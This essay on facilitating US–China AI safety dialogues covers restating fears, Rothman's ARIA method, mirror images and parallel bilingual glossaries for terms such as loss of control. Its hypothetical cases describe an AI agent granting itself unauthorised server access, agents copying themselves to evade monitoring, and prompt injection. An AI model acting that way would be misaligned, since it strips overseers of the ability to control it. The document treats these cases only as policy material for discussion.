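A facilitator can check whether both statements could be true at once. "Companies should report incidents within a day" and "companies should tell their own regulator first" can both be right, but "foreign inspectors must examine the model" contradicts "no foreigner may examine the model." With the second pair, participants can restate each other's reasons rather than their demands, since the reasons may be compatible. Some hardening of positions is also less harmful in a workshop than in a negotiation. If the two sides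 only seemed to agree, it is better for them to find out in the workshop than after their governments have announced something.

Pruitt, Crocker and Hanes report in *Influence Strategies* that Johnson also found that a warm restatement increases trust but makes the other person concede less, probably because he thinks he is winning. The paper notes that this may apply only to competitive situations. An American who restates a Chinese view with great sympathy should add that he is describing the view, not agreeing with it.

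Facilitators shouldn't expect restating to convert anyone. In *Counterargumentation Inhibition as a Mediator of the Role-Playing--Attitude-Change Relationship* (Little, 1972), people who improvised a speech or letter against their own opinion tended to think of more counterarguments. A research summary by the Institute for Public Relations suggests that people find an opposing argument more acceptable when they build it from their own values than when they imagine someone with different ones. After an accurate restatement, the facilitator could therefore ask, "Is there a reason for this policy that you would accept yourself?"

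Having people do each other's job may work better than having them describe it. In *Exchanging Social Positions*, an experiment with 88 participants, pairs who swapped positions in a cooperative task were better at resolving a conflict caused by their different perspectives. In an AI workshop, an American could draft the incident report that a Chinese laboratory would send abroad, while a Chinese scientist decided whether the US government should believe it. But the evidence for all these methods comes from settings quite different from a diplomatic dialogue. Kellerman's *Role Reversal in Psychodrama* mentions a paper that ended with twenty-six hypotheses about how role reversal works, most of which nobody had yet tested.

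### From a slogan to a usable disagreement

In one of the invented meeting's mixed groups, two participants make statements that could have come from a government website. Professor Zhao says that AI must always remain under human control and that no country should use safety as a pretext to hold back another. Dr Reed, an American, replies that trust requires transparency.

The facilitator offers a case. "A company's AI agent has worked well for three days. Overnight, the engineers find that it has given itself access to a server it had no permission to use. They can still switch it off. Should the company tell anyone outside?" Zhao says no, because people are still in control. Reed says yes, because the engineers don't know what else the agent has done.

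Zhao and Reed now disagree about something specific, but each may still be defending his country's position. The facilitator asks, "Would everyone at home agree with you?" Zhao says that some engineers he knows would tell the regulator at once, while their managers would worry that the regulator might suspend the product. Reed admits that many American company lawyers would side with Zhao.

The facilitator asks what would go wrong if companies followed the other rule. Zhao expects companies would look for fewer problems if they had to report each one. Reed thinks a company could be sure it can switch an agent off and be wrong.

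The two rules are incompatible, but both predictions could be true, so the facilitator works with the predictions. The facilitator asks, "Dr Reed, can you give Professor Zhao's reason in a way that he would accept?" Reed says that companies would hide their problems. Zhao corrects him, saying that companies would take care not to find any. Reed tries again, and Zhao accepts the new version. Zhao then restates Reed's reason and gets it right the first time.

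Finally, the facilitator asks, "What evidence would make you change your rule?" Zhao would reconsider if tests showed that agents with unauthorised access often survived attempts to shut them down. Reed would want to know whether early reporting had made companies in other industries search less carefully.

The group writes down the result without names: "We disagree about whether a company should report unauthorised access by an AI agent that it can still switch off. Early reports may discourage companies from looking for problems, but late ones may come after the company has lost control." They add the two kinds of evidence. An official in either capital could use this record, unlike the two sentences that began the conversation.

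### What a note-taker can count

Rouhana argues that practitioners should define beforehand what changes they want a workshop to produce. For candour, a note-taker could count:

- disagreements between members of the same delegation in front of the other side
- claims that do not appear in the speaker's government's published documents
- admissions that the speaker doesn't know something, or that his own side has a weakness
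- questions to the other side that build on its previous answer.

Rates are more useful than totals. If 4 of 50 contributions fit these categories in the first day's mixed groups and 15 of 60 in the second day's, the share has risen from 8% to 25%. The rates should come from similar sessions, because comparing a plenary with a small group would mostly measure the difference between the formats. Two note-takers should count separately, since large differences between their counts would mean that the categories are too vague.

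Counting the second category requires someone who reads both languages, because a claim that is new to an American may have been in a Chinese newspaper for months. A delegation can also stage a disagreement to look open, and a candid remark can be wrong. The third party still has to judge whether what participants say is worth hearing, because the counts only measure whether they have stopped reciting talking points.

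Participants should know about the counting in advance, but the facilitator shouldn't announce the scores during the meeting, or some people will start performing. The note-takers should keep only the totals. A list of who contradicted whom in the Chinese delegation, or of what American employees had admitted about their companies, would be dangerous if it leaked.

### The risk of speaking off script

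Candid remarks help the facilitator but put the speaker at risk. She could lose her job, her security clearance or her permission to travel, and she may face legal trouble if she has revealed something confidential. Leaving out names gives her little protection if she is the only person at the meeting who works on her subject. For example, a note that "a Chinese specialist in model testing" disagreed with Beijing may identify her as surely as her name would.

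The facilitator shouldn't thank anyone for being brave or point out that a remark departs from government policy. He can simply ask the next question. Participants should also have until the end of the day to withdraw a remark from the notes, although the others will still have heard it.

When a participant reveals something sensitive, it is also better not to press for more details about it. If a company scientist mentions that a test went badly, the group can ask what kind of test would have caught the problem earlier. Asking for details of the failure puts her in a worse position and makes the other participants less willing to speak openly.

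### When candour misleads the other side

Another objection is that participants who speak frankly but have no authority can give a false impression of their government's position. Suppose several Chinese scientists say privately that they would welcome early incident reports. The American delegation tells U.S. officials that China is ready for an agreement, and the officials are annoyed when Beijing refuses. The scientists were honest, but the Americans would have predicted the refusal better from China's official statements.

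Something like this may have happened in the nuclear dialogue, where an American who listened only to the Chinese participants could have thought official talks were close. A government could also deliberately encourage this mistake by letting unofficial visitors suggest a flexibility that it can later deny.

Edelman treats deniability as an advantage. He says in the podcast that people outside government "are not the government" and can explore ideas because governments have "total deniability". He is right that few officials would let such talks go ahead if they were bound by every idea raised. But deniability protects the government that disowns an idea, not the people on the other side who believed in it.

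The facilitator can reduce the risk of personal views being mistaken for government policy by asking speakers to say whether a claim is their own view, their guess about what their government thinks, or something their government has published. The notes should keep that label. An American who reports that "three Chinese scientists personally favoured early reports" gives Washington accurate and possibly useful information, but shortening this to "the Chinese favour early reports" would wrongly attribute the scientists' view to a government that wasn't at the talks.

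## Bringing out fears and threat perceptions

Once participants have put the official statements aside, the third party can ask what they are afraid of. According to the Weatherhead Center's *In Conversation with Herbert C. Kelman*, Kelman held more than seventy workshops and working-group sessions at which Israelis and Palestinians discussed the needs, fears and concerns that an agreement would have to address. *Prof Lauds Workshops On Mid-East Tensions* (Ho, 1990) reported that he described a workshop as a "systematic process of mutual reassurance". The reassurance comes last, after each side has heard the other's fears.

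### The procedure step by step

Kelman's standard format puts concerns before solutions, and Demirdöğen notes that participants also need to understand each other's priorities and constraints first. In the invented meeting, this could work as follows:

1. In the long plenary on the first morning, three members of one delegation take 15 minutes to say what their side needs and fears. Nobody rebuts them.
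2. The other delegation asks clarifying questions for 15 minutes.
3. The listeners restate the fears for 10 minutes, and the speakers have 5 minutes to correct them. The delegations then swap roles and repeat the first three steps.
4. In the afternoon plenary, each side describes its political constraints at home.
5. On the second day, the mixed groups look for actions that would reassure each side and that those constraints would allow.

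A statement of fear is useful when the speaker explains who might do something, what would follow, and why they expect it. For example, "We are afraid that if our laboratories share test results, Washington will use them to decide which chips we may buy" gives listeners much more to ask about than "We worry about American hegemony."

Participants sometimes use a question to dispute a fear rather than to understand it. Someone who asks "Why would Washington care about your test results?" is telling the speaker that her fear is silly, whereas "Would you worry as much if only a summary left the country?" is a request for information. If the facilitator isn't sure which kind of question he has heard, he can ask the questioner, "What answer would surprise you?"

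*I understand you feel that way, but I feel this way* points out that taking another person's perspective happens in the mind, where the other person can't see it, so listeners have to restate the fear aloud. They don't have to agree that it is justified. *Feeling heard* suggests that people can disagree and still feel heard. How heard people felt accounted for about 30% of the variation in their intentions to avoid another conversation with the same partner.

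The constraints show which reassurances are unrealistic. An American could explain that some members of Congress want much tougher limits on chip sales, and that giving Chinese institutions access to the most capable American models is what the analyst Paul Triolo calls "politically radioactive". Both points appear in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026). A Chinese scientist might explain that her ministry couldn't accept a safety test that only Americans had designed.

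Speakers should also say whose fear they are describing. In a workshop Kaufman ran on the border dispute between Ecuador and Peru, participants didn't know whose needs to present. The public wanted recognition and respect for the dead, governments were thinking about elections, and the armed forces wanted to justify new weapons. An AI company's fear of losing customers may likewise be quite different from its government's fear of losing a war.

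### Rothman's ARIA sequence

Jay Rothman's ARIA method, named after its adversarial, reflexive, integrative and action stages, starts with an argument. In Kaufman's version, each side prepares its case for twenty minutes, and the two sides then debate for at least half an hour without proposing solutions. They debate again, each arguing the other's position. The next day, they work out why each side holds its position. They can do this in groups of three, where one person speaks, another repeats what she said, and the third coaches them and notes the needs that come up. In the integrative stage, everyone sits in one semicircle and looks for options that meet both sides' needs. The action stage is about promoting those options.

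Kaufman favors starting with an argument because, he says, people find it easier to listen once they have stated their convictions in front of their adversaries. Arguing also shows that they can defend their community, which makes them more credible at home. But he admits that the debate often becomes "a dialogue of the deaf", and that some Japanese, Burmese and Thai participants found it very hard to argue like this.

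No study seems to have compared ARIA with Kelman's order. The closest evidence comes from *The Effect of Perspective-Giving on Postconflict Reconciliation. An Experimental Approach* (2017), an experiment with 429 former combatants and members of conflict-affected communities in Colombia, who discussed the country's future in mixed groups. Attitudes towards the ex-combatants improved more when the organisers asked participants to speak from personal experience than when the group followed an argumentation protocol or had no special instructions. That counts somewhat against opening with a debate, although the experiment didn't test a debate followed by a reflexive stage.

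Kelman's order also suits the invented meeting better because Kaufman spends two days on the first two stages alone. But the debate with reversed roles could still help if the two delegations keep interrupting each other's accounts of their fears with counterarguments. Kaufman found that people asked to argue for the other side usually present its most extreme position. Twenty minutes of such a debate would at least let each delegation hear its own aims as the other understands them.

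### Mirror images, attribution error and the security dilemma

Open models, which anyone can download and modify, can produce mirror images, in which each side sees only the other as aggressive. MacCarthy and Schonander note that the Trump administration praised such models for their "geostrategic value" in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. They write that China releases open models to embed its technology in infrastructure at home and abroad. An American may see the American models as a gift to the world and the Chinese ones as a bid for influence, while a Chinese colleague may see the reverse.

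Attribution error, the habit of explaining an adversary's hostile acts, but not its friendly ones, by its character, can also affect how Chinese scientists see Washington. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to its Fable and Mythos models. It later lifted the controls on Fable 5 but limited Mythos 5 to approved American users. A suspicious Chinese scientist could take the order as proof that Washington wants to hold China back, and assume that Washington eased the controls only because businesses complained. The facilitator could ask him what the US government would have to do to earn some credit from him.

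A security dilemma can arise even if neither side misjudges the other. One country does something to protect itself, which makes another country less safe, and the second country responds in kind. Both can end up less secure although neither wanted to attack. The newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reports that Cai Cuihong of Fudan University described this paradox in the AI competition in May 2026.

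Anthropic's Mythos model is a recent example. In April 2026 the company announced that it had found previously unknown software weaknesses, and set up Project Glasswing to help organisations defend themselves. The project grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese. Even if a Chinese security official believes that Anthropic's purpose is defensive, he can see that an American company may know of weaknesses in software that China also uses. That gives him a good reason to want a similar model, which would alarm Americans. Better understanding won't remove this problem unless one side also acts to make the other safer.

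### A table of fears for the invented meeting

The four mixed groups could each take one topic and discuss both sides' fears about it. The table below gives them a starting point. Most of its positions and fears come from public statements made in 2025 and 2026, but some of the fears are inferences the participants would have to check. The evidence and reassuring actions are invented suggestions.

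On the American side, MacCarthy and Schonander report that Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants tighter export controls to keep the largest possible lead over China. He also wants AI safety agreements to place some constraints on China and modest ones on the United States. Bessent said that the official talks should keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Developers of open models have trouble doing this, because users can alter a downloaded model without the developer's knowledge. Triolo suggested red lines around several dangers, including "autonomous military escalation". Amodei's September essay implies a fear of falling behind while slowing down for safety.

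On the Chinese side, according to the newsletter, Cai would not accept risk assessments that the United States had defined alone, and she warned against using AI security to justify restrictions on civilian AI and open models. MacCarthy and Schonander expect Beijing to see pressure on open models as a "backdoor" attempt to make China less competitive. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua CISS warned that a country might mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. Her colleague Sun Chenghao called a total ban on AI in nuclear command unrealistic and wanted agreed red lines instead. According to an essay from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a foreign policy think tank, loss of control over AI could cause nuclear, biological and financial security problems.

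| Topic and side | Stated position | Underlying fear | Evidence that would lower the fear | Reassuring action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls, American | Keep advanced chips from China | China takes the lead in AI and uses it for military power | Reliable records of what buyers use the chips for | China lets a neutral auditor visit a sample of data centres |
| Export controls, Chinese | Lift the controls | Washington uses safety as an excuse to hold China back | Controls don't tighten after China shares safety results | The US promises in writing to keep safety results out of licensing decisions |
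| Open models, American | Keep powerful models from criminals and terrorists | Attackers remove the safeguards from a Chinese model | Tests show that the model lacks dangerous abilities even without safeguards | Chinese developers run such tests before release and publish their methods |
| Open models, Chinese | Don't restrict open models | Safety rules shut Chinese models out of foreign markets | American open models face the same rules | The US applies any proposed test to American models first |
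| Military use, American | Set red lines for military AI | An autonomous Chinese system escalates a clash before anyone can stop it | Exercises show that commanders can halt such systems | China explains in general terms who can halt them |
| Military use, Chinese | Agree on red lines, not a total ban | The US mistakes a malfunction for an attack | In a drill, US officers ask before they respond | The US agrees to ask about suspected malfunctions through the incident channel |
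| Loss of control, American | Accept limits only if China does | American laboratories slow down and Chinese ones overtake them | A reliable way to detect large training runs | Chinese laboratories announce large training runs in advance |
| Loss of control, Chinese | Write the safety framework together | American rules bind China, but an uncontrolled system still causes a crisis | American laboratories accept tests that Chinese scientists helped design | An American laboratory runs such a test and shares the result |

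Participants can judge a reassuring action as they would a recited talking point, by asking whether an aggressive government would be less likely to take it than a defensive one. For example, an American might think there is a 50% chance that Beijing's aims are defensive. If 95% of defensive governments and 90% of aggressive ones would sign a statement of good intentions, Beijing's signature should raise his estimate only to 51%. If 60% of defensive governments but only 15% of aggressive ones would admit a neutral auditor, Beijing's admitting one should raise it from 50% to 80%. These figures are invented, but a group can ask the same question about every action in the last column. The group should also ask the frightened side, "If they did this tomorrow, what would you still worry about?"

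### What experiments found about being heard

In *The power of being heard*, Bruneau and Saxe (2012) tested the exchange at the centre of this procedure. Their first experiment took place in Phoenix, Arizona, six months after the state passed a disputed immigration law, and involved 76 Mexican immigrants and 47 White Americans. They randomly assigned each participant to be a speaker or a listener. Speakers wrote to a partner from the other group about the hardest problems facing their own group. Listeners read such a message from their partner and summarised it in their own words without giving an opinion. Participants and their partners could see each other on video but communicated only by text. The partners were secretly working for the researchers.

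The second experiment compared 65 Palestinians in Ramallah with 59 Israelis in Tel Aviv. It added a third condition, in which participants read an essay from the other side and wrote their own, but had no partner. The table shows how much attitudes towards the other group changed on a 100-point scale. "Unclear" marks changes that could easily be due to chance.

| Group | After speaking | After listening | Without a partner |
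|---|---|---|---|
| Mexican immigrants | +1.5 (unclear) | −4.2 | not tested |
| White Americans | +2.9 | +6.8 | not tested |
| Palestinians | +8.2 | +1.5 (unclear) | −0.05 (unclear) |
| Israelis | +2.9 (unclear) | +5.6 | +3.4 (unclear) |

Bruneau and Saxe concluded that the weaker group benefits more from being heard and the stronger group from listening. Palestinians without a partner wrote at least as much as those who had one, yet their attitudes didn't improve, so expressing a grievance was not enough. Attitudes improved more among Palestinian speakers who thought their partner had summarised their points well. Finding the partner likeable or empathetic made no clear difference.

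Listeners should restate a fear accurately rather than offer sympathy, which may do harm. Carroll's *An Experimental Assessment of Empathy Compared to Perspective Taking on Minority Group* summarises a study by Vorauer and Quesnel of White and Indigenous Canadians. Minority members came to think that their group had lower status in society when others empathised with them rather than trying to see things from their perspective.

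The evidence for a difference between strong and weak groups is less solid than the table suggests. The Mexican immigrants' gain from speaking was too small to distinguish from chance, and so was the difference between Israelis who spoke and Israelis who listened. Bruneau and Saxe used power to explain the pattern but did not measure it. They based their prediction partly on an earlier study, which found that powerful people are less likely to take another person's perspective. FORRT's *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records one attempt to repeat that study, and it failed.

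The second experiment also measured attitudes a week later, when no significant change remained. This seems consistent with Kelman's account, in which new attitudes can exist beside the old distrust, and the distrust returns in full force when circumstances change. An organiser should have participants write down the fears and the possible reassurances before they leave, because the goodwill may not last.

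Nobody seems to have repeated the two experiments exactly, but later studies support parts of them. *Do you get us?* (Livingstone, Windeatt and colleagues, 2020) describes six experiments with 1,195 people, including Leave and Remain voters in Britain. Participants read an invented report that another group either understood or misunderstood theirs. Those told it understood them had better attitudes towards it (a correlation of 0.25) and were slightly more willing to engage with it (0.12). A correlation of 0.25 means that, in a random pair with one person who read each version, the one told their group was understood would have the better attitude about 64% of the time, compared with 50% if the report made no difference. The effect reversed when the other group was older adults.

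The evidence of lasting change is better for listeners. *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?* (Kalla and Broockman, 2023) found that conversations in which people heard about an outgroup member's experience durably reduced exclusionary attitudes. The conversations worked just as well without prompts to imagine the other person's perspective. A facilitator can therefore skip asking listeners to "put yourself in their shoes" and give that time to the speaker.

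Better feelings may not change what people do. In *Intergroup Meta-Respect Perceptions in a Context of Conflict*, Jewish and Arab participants who learned that the other group respected theirs felt more respect and hope, but were no more willing to meet its members.

The participants in these studies were not senior scientists. It also isn't obvious which delegation in the invented meeting is weaker, since China is at a disadvantage on chips, for example, but not on open models. Both delegations should therefore speak and listen, and the Americans should take particular care when restating Chinese fears about chips.

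### Bluffs, intelligence and competing grievances

If expressing fears brings reassurances, a delegation has a reason to invent some. An American could pretend to be terrified of Chinese open models to get a competitor's product banned. The third party can ask what evidence would reduce the fear, and what the speaker's side already does to protect itself. Someone who has really worried about a danger for years can usually answer both questions. A new fear is also suspicious if it appears as soon as the other side has dealt with the old one. Participants have less to gain from bluffing in a workshop than in a negotiation, since nobody in the room can grant a concession.

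Real fears can be more dangerous to reveal, because an adversary can learn from them where to apply pressure. Jeannette Chu, a former American diplomat who worked on export controls in Beijing, argued in July 2026 that AI talks help the United States see China's successes and failures. According to Chow, she said that without the talks Washington would be less able to understand or exploit China's vulnerabilities, a remark that Chinese participants can also read.

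Participants can usually discuss what they fear the other country will do without revealing much about their own weaknesses. For example, it is fairly safe to say "We fear that you would mistake a malfunction for an attack," but saying "Our monitoring would miss an agent that copied itself to another server" may help an attacker. Each delegation should check its statement for such disclosures at its separate meeting before the workshop, and leave out system names, test thresholds and dates.

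The two sides may also start to compete over who has suffered more. Kelman notes that in some conflicts both sides see themselves as victims, and he doubts that historians or lawyers can settle the matter for them. AI scientists have grievances too, though not over deaths on the scale of the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. If the Chinese scientists bring up export controls, the Americans may respond with accusations of stolen technology, and the argument can take up an hour. The facilitator could ask, "What do you expect to happen in the next two years because of this?" The participants can then talk about a danger that someone could still prevent, without deciding who was wronged first.

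### When the fears are accurate

One objection to the whole procedure is that some fears are justified. McGuire wants safety agreements to constrain China's AI development, and MacCarthy and Schonander say plainly that export controls aim to limit what Chinese models can do. A Chinese scientist who thought the controls were mostly bureaucratic confusion might leave more worried after hearing this.

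Whether understanding helps depends on what each side would do if it trusted the other. For example, two countries might each choose between racing and holding back, and each might value both holding back at 4 points, racing alone at 3, both racing at 2 and holding back alone at 0. Holding back is then the better choice for a country that is more than two-thirds sure the other will do the same. A workshop that raises its confidence from 50% to 80% could change its decision. But if racing alone is worth 5 points, racing is better whatever the other country does, so more trust won't change the decision.

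Loss of control is probably closer to the first case, since neither country gains if its own system escapes. Competition for the lead in chips looks more like the second, but an honest answer can still be useful. If the Americans confirm that no safety measure would persuade Washington to lift the controls, the Chinese scientists can stop offering safety measures in exchange. The group can record that both delegations think this fear is accurate, and spend the rest of the session on how to tell a malfunction from an attack.

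## Building a bilingual glossary

Before two delegations can discuss how to tell a malfunction from an attack, each needs to know what the other calls a malfunction. A parallel glossary, which lists shared terms and each side's separate definitions, can help by keeping the differences visible. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue has been working on one for AI since 2023, though it originally planned to write something else.

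### From a joint glossary to two parallel ones

The two teams founded a working group on terminology at the seventh round of their dialogue. It first met on August 10, 2023, by video. Tsinghua CISS reported that the experts discussed a list of entries and agreed that each side would explain how it understood them. At the second meeting, on September 19, they compared 25 overlapping entries and agreed to release a joint glossary later (Tsinghua CISS, *CISS Holds the 2nd Meeting of the Terminology Working Group*, 2023).

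The two sides instead published two glossaries in August 2024, and the Chinese one had 26 entries. At a round in Munich in February 2025, they proposed twenty terms about AI risk, and each side then defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). The Americans added one more term on January 20, 2026, apparently "loss of control", since Tsinghua CISS released its own text on that term the same day.

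Neither side seems to have explained publicly why it gave up the joint glossary. Brookings (2024) justifies parallel glossaries as a way for each team to understand precisely what the other means. Dong Ting of Tsinghua, quoted in Xu's *Dialogue turns spotlight on human-centered AI use* (2025), also cared less about agreeing on definitions than about "understanding why we define things differently". Official documents may also have played a part, since a joint definition of autonomous weapons would have had to depart from a Pentagon directive, from a paper China had submitted to the United Nations, or from both. People without government posts have little reason to risk such a departure.

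Separate definitions are quicker to write, because neither team needs the other's consent, and nobody has to accept a vague compromise. Each side can also update its own text when policy or technology changes. But governments can't copy the result into an agreement, since it contains no common wording.

Readers also have to find the differences themselves, because neither glossary marks which terms the two sides define alike. For "decision point", the Americans define a point in space and time at which a commander expects to make a key decision. The Chinese authors offer "decision-making" as the nearest Chinese concept and describe how a commander reaches a decision. A reader who sees the same heading in both lists could easily miss the difference. Xu's article in *China Daily* calls the result a "shared glossary", which could lead an official to think the two sides agree on the definitions.

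### Autonomous weapons

The American team took its definition of an autonomous weapon from a Pentagon directive of January 2023. Once activated, such a weapon can choose and attack targets without further action by an operator. It still counts as autonomous if an operator is watching and can override it.

The Chinese entry doesn't define the term in this way. Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024) draws instead on the paper that China submitted to the United Nations in 2022, which would have states ban "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulate "acceptable" ones. An unacceptable weapon has at least these five features:

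- It carries enough force to kill.
- No human intervenes or has control at any time during the mission.
- Nobody can stop it after activation.
- It kills regardless of the conditions, the situation or the target.
- It learns from its surroundings and extends its own functions beyond what people predicted.

An acceptable weapon may be highly autonomous, but it has to remain under human control, allow people to intervene at any time and comply with the laws of war.

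The Americans therefore described a type of weapon, while the Chinese described what states should ban. The table applies both texts to four invented weapons, on the assumptions that a weapon is unacceptable only if it has all five features and that people use acceptable weapons lawfully.

| Invented weapon | Autonomous (US) | Unacceptable (China) | Acceptable (China) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A drone that steers itself but attacks only targets that a person has picked | No | No | Yes |
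| A ship's gun that fires at approaching boats by itself, while an operator can stop it | Yes | No | Yes |
| A drone that attacks one type of radar and that nobody can recall | Yes | No | No |
| A drone that nobody can stop, that kills anyone it meets and that learns new ways to attack | Yes | Yes | No |

The radar drone fits neither category. It doesn't kill indiscriminately or learn, so it isn't unacceptable, but nobody can intervene, so it isn't acceptable either. The last drone would endanger its own side, and few armed forces would want it, so they would give up little under a ban on such weapons. An American who hears that China supports banning unacceptable autonomous weapons may think the ban would cover the radar drone, or even the ship's gun.

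### Loss of control

The American glossary defines loss of control as a context in which "humans are unable to direct or oversee an AI system". Possible causes include misalignment, meaning the system pursues goals its developers didn't intend, and the system's ability to deceive people, improve itself or copy itself.

The Chinese term for "loss of control" is 失控 (*shikong*). Li Qiang, a specialist in military law, defines it in Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025). He notes that Chinese literature has no established definition of the term for AI, and builds one from the ordinary meaning of control. He considers an AI system out of control if it "fails to operate in accordance with human-intended objectives", or if people can't effectively oversee it and intervene.

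The word "or" makes the Chinese definition wider. If an AI agent deletes the wrong files and the engineers switch it off at once, the case fits the Chinese definition because the agent didn't do what people intended. It probably doesn't fit the American one, although someone could argue that the engineers were briefly unable to direct the agent. Li Qiang also includes a model that helps terrorists learn how to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. The model may be doing exactly what its user asks, and most American researchers would call this misuse.

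The difference would matter if the two governments exchanged incident reports. Each country might have 100 cases in a year in which an AI system does something unintended, including 5 in which the developers can't stop it. China would then report 100 losses of control and the United States would report 5. An American official could conclude that Chinese systems were twenty times as dangerous, although the two countries had identical records.

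A glossary entry is also a poor guide to what an individual scientist will say. In the invented conversation about an agent that gave itself access to a server, Professor Zhao thought the company was still in control because it could switch the agent off. Under Li Qiang's definition, the same case would arguably be a loss of control.

Li Qiang also borrows two tests that international lawyers use to decide whether a state controls an armed group. A state has "overall control" if it supports the group and also organises, coordinates or plans its military actions. "Effective control" requires proof that the state ordered the particular acts. Li Qiang suggests putting an AI system in place of the armed group. A company that trains an agent and plans its work might then have overall control of it, but not effective control of a hack that the company never ordered. This could help the scientists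 talk about degrees of control. But the legal tests help to settle who is responsible, while an engineer mainly wants to know whether the agent will stop when told to.

### One Chinese word for safety and security

Even the name of the subject is hard to translate. Before the AI talks began, Li Bin, a nuclear expert at Tsinghua, explained why in *Chinese Thinking On Nuclear Weapons* (Li, 2015). He wrote that English speakers generally use "security" for protection against deliberate attacks and "safety" for protection against accidents and natural disasters, whereas the Chinese word 安全 (*anquan*) covers harm from any cause.

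Both "AI safety" and "AI security" can therefore become 人工智能安全. Tsinghua's English report on the working group's second meeting mentions "AI security governance", while Li Qiang's text translates the title of a government document as "AI Safety Governance Framework". Both probably translate the same Chinese phrase. The framework's "safety guardrails" also cover data leaks and prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions to a model. Americans would normally put both problems under security.

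The usual Chinese word for both "safety" and "security" is *anquan*. If an American proposes that the scientists discuss safety and leave security to their governments, and the interpreter uses *anquan* for both, the Chinese delegation will hear a contradictory proposal to discuss *anquan* and also leave it to their governments.

A better translation would solve only part of the problem. Li Bin writes that people in China tend to see safety and security as intertwined and to think they should address both at once. This view has some merit for AI, since an agent that obeys an attacker's hidden instruction can look just like one that has malfunctioned.

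Nuclear specialists found a second Chinese word to distinguish security from safety. A US–Chinese glossary from 2008 uses 核安全 for "nuclear security" in its Chinese title. The P5 Working Group's *P5 Glossary of Key Nuclear Terms* (2022), which the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain compiled, uses 核安全 for nuclear safety and 核安保 (*he anbao*) for nuclear security. AI scientists could borrow 安保, although it may make people think of guards and locks. It is simpler to ask speakers whether they mean an accident, an attack, or a system acting against its developers' wishes.

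### The nuclear glossaries

A committee of the US National Academy of Sciences and the Chinese Scientists Group on Arms Control produced the 2008 glossary after almost twenty years of meetings. Even with interpreters and bilingual members, they often found that they understood the same term differently. In April 2006 they decided that a glossary was feasible, and the Chinese group drafted the first list of terms. The two sides then worked by email and at meetings in Beijing, had experts in both countries review the text, and agreed on the final version in November 2007.

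The National Academies' *English-Chinese, Chinese-English Nuclear Security Glossary* contains about 1,000 terms. For most of them, the committees only agreed on a translation. They planned to define about a hundred, according to the National Academies, and tried to write a single definition for each and give it in both languages. If people used a term in several ways even within one language, the committees listed the different meanings. For example, the glossary has two definitions of "national technical means", a country's own methods of checking whether others comply with a treaty.

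The American and Chinese participants could not agree on a definition of "limited deterrence". The glossary entry records the lack of consensus and adds notes on how some people use the term. According to Kulacki's *Chickens Talking With Ducks*, an American on the project had found the term in Chinese military texts and based an interpretation of China's nuclear policy on it. American analysts took it to mean that China was preparing to fight and win a nuclear war. The Chinese participants answered that the term had no authority and that the American definition did not describe their country's policy. Because analysts were already using the term, telling readers it was in dispute was more helpful than leaving it out, though leaving it out would have been easier.

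The committees missed another source of confusion. Their glossary translates "deterrence" as 威慑 (*weishe*), but Kulacki found that China's missile force used *weishe* for coercion and a different word, *ezhi*, for deterrence. The officers and the civilian experts had never worked on terminology together. An American who used the glossary to read the officers' textbook would have mistaken passages about coercion for passages about deterrence.

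The AI glossary may have a similar gap, because the Chinese working group of 2024 listed nobody from an AI company. Engineers at these companies may use 失控 in a way that none of the group's members would recognise, and a meeting of AI scientists is a good place to find out whether they do.

The National Academies credit the 2008 project with leading to the five powers' glossary. The five governments set up a working group in 2011, and China coordinated it. The first edition came out in 2015, nine years after the scientists decided to start. The scientists probably don't deserve all the credit, because a treaty conference in 2010 had already called for more transparency about nuclear weapons. The five governments presented the 2022 edition as a response to that call.

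The five worked by consensus, which made it hard to include the most contentious terms. The Diplomat's *US-China Strategic Nuclear Terminology* (2016) reports that Li Bin found several of them missing from the first edition, including "arms race" and "threat". Li explains in his 2015 article that when Chinese officials promise not to join an arms race, they mean that they won't compete for global dominance. They don't rule out building more missiles in response to American missile defences. An American who didn't know this could later accuse China of breaking its promise. The 2022 edition has only three entries on strategic policy, though it includes technical terms such as "detonator".

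A good glossary may also leave the main dispute unresolved. In 2011, three years after the scientists published theirs, Kulacki wrote that the nuclear talks were "going nowhere". The Americans fully understood China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first, but they still doubted it.

### A procedure for the invented meeting

The twenty-four scientists could do most of this work by email in the two months before they meet:

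1. **Choose.** The third party asks every participant which words have caused confusion, and when. Six terms are enough. "Robot" stays off the list unless someone has actually misunderstood it.
2. **Define separately.** Each delegation writes two sentences per term in its own language, with one example that fits and one that doesn't. It also notes whether the definition is official, common among engineers or its own proposal.
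3. **Exchange.** Each side translates its text, and a bilingual member of the other side checks the translation.
4. **Mark.** Both sides provisionally label each pair of definitions as the same, overlapping or different.
5. **Test.** Both sides apply the definitions to short invented cases and correct the labels.
6. **Publish.** The third party prints the definitions side by side in both languages, with the labels and a statement that they bind nobody.
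7. **Revise.** Each entry carries a date, and the two sides review it after a year.

A delegation that can't agree on a definition should submit two. For example, Brookings' *Chinese perspectives on strategic stability engagement with the United States* reports that Chinese scholars disagree about what "strategic stability" means. Some apply it to relations between states in general, while others use it for a situation where nobody has much incentive to launch a nuclear attack or start an arms race. A single Chinese definition would hide this disagreement from the Americans.

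Translations are worth checking. In Li Qiang's text, a Chinese sentence warns what terrorists could do if people fail to manage dangerous knowledge effectively. The English version begins "Without insufficient management", which literally means the opposite.

For the test, each side could contribute five cases per term. Suppose the Chinese definition of loss of control covers eight of the ten cases, and the American one covers four of those eight and no others. Both definitions then cover four of the eight cases that at least one covers, an overlap of 50%. The figure depends on which cases the two sides choose, so it is only a rough guide to the right label.

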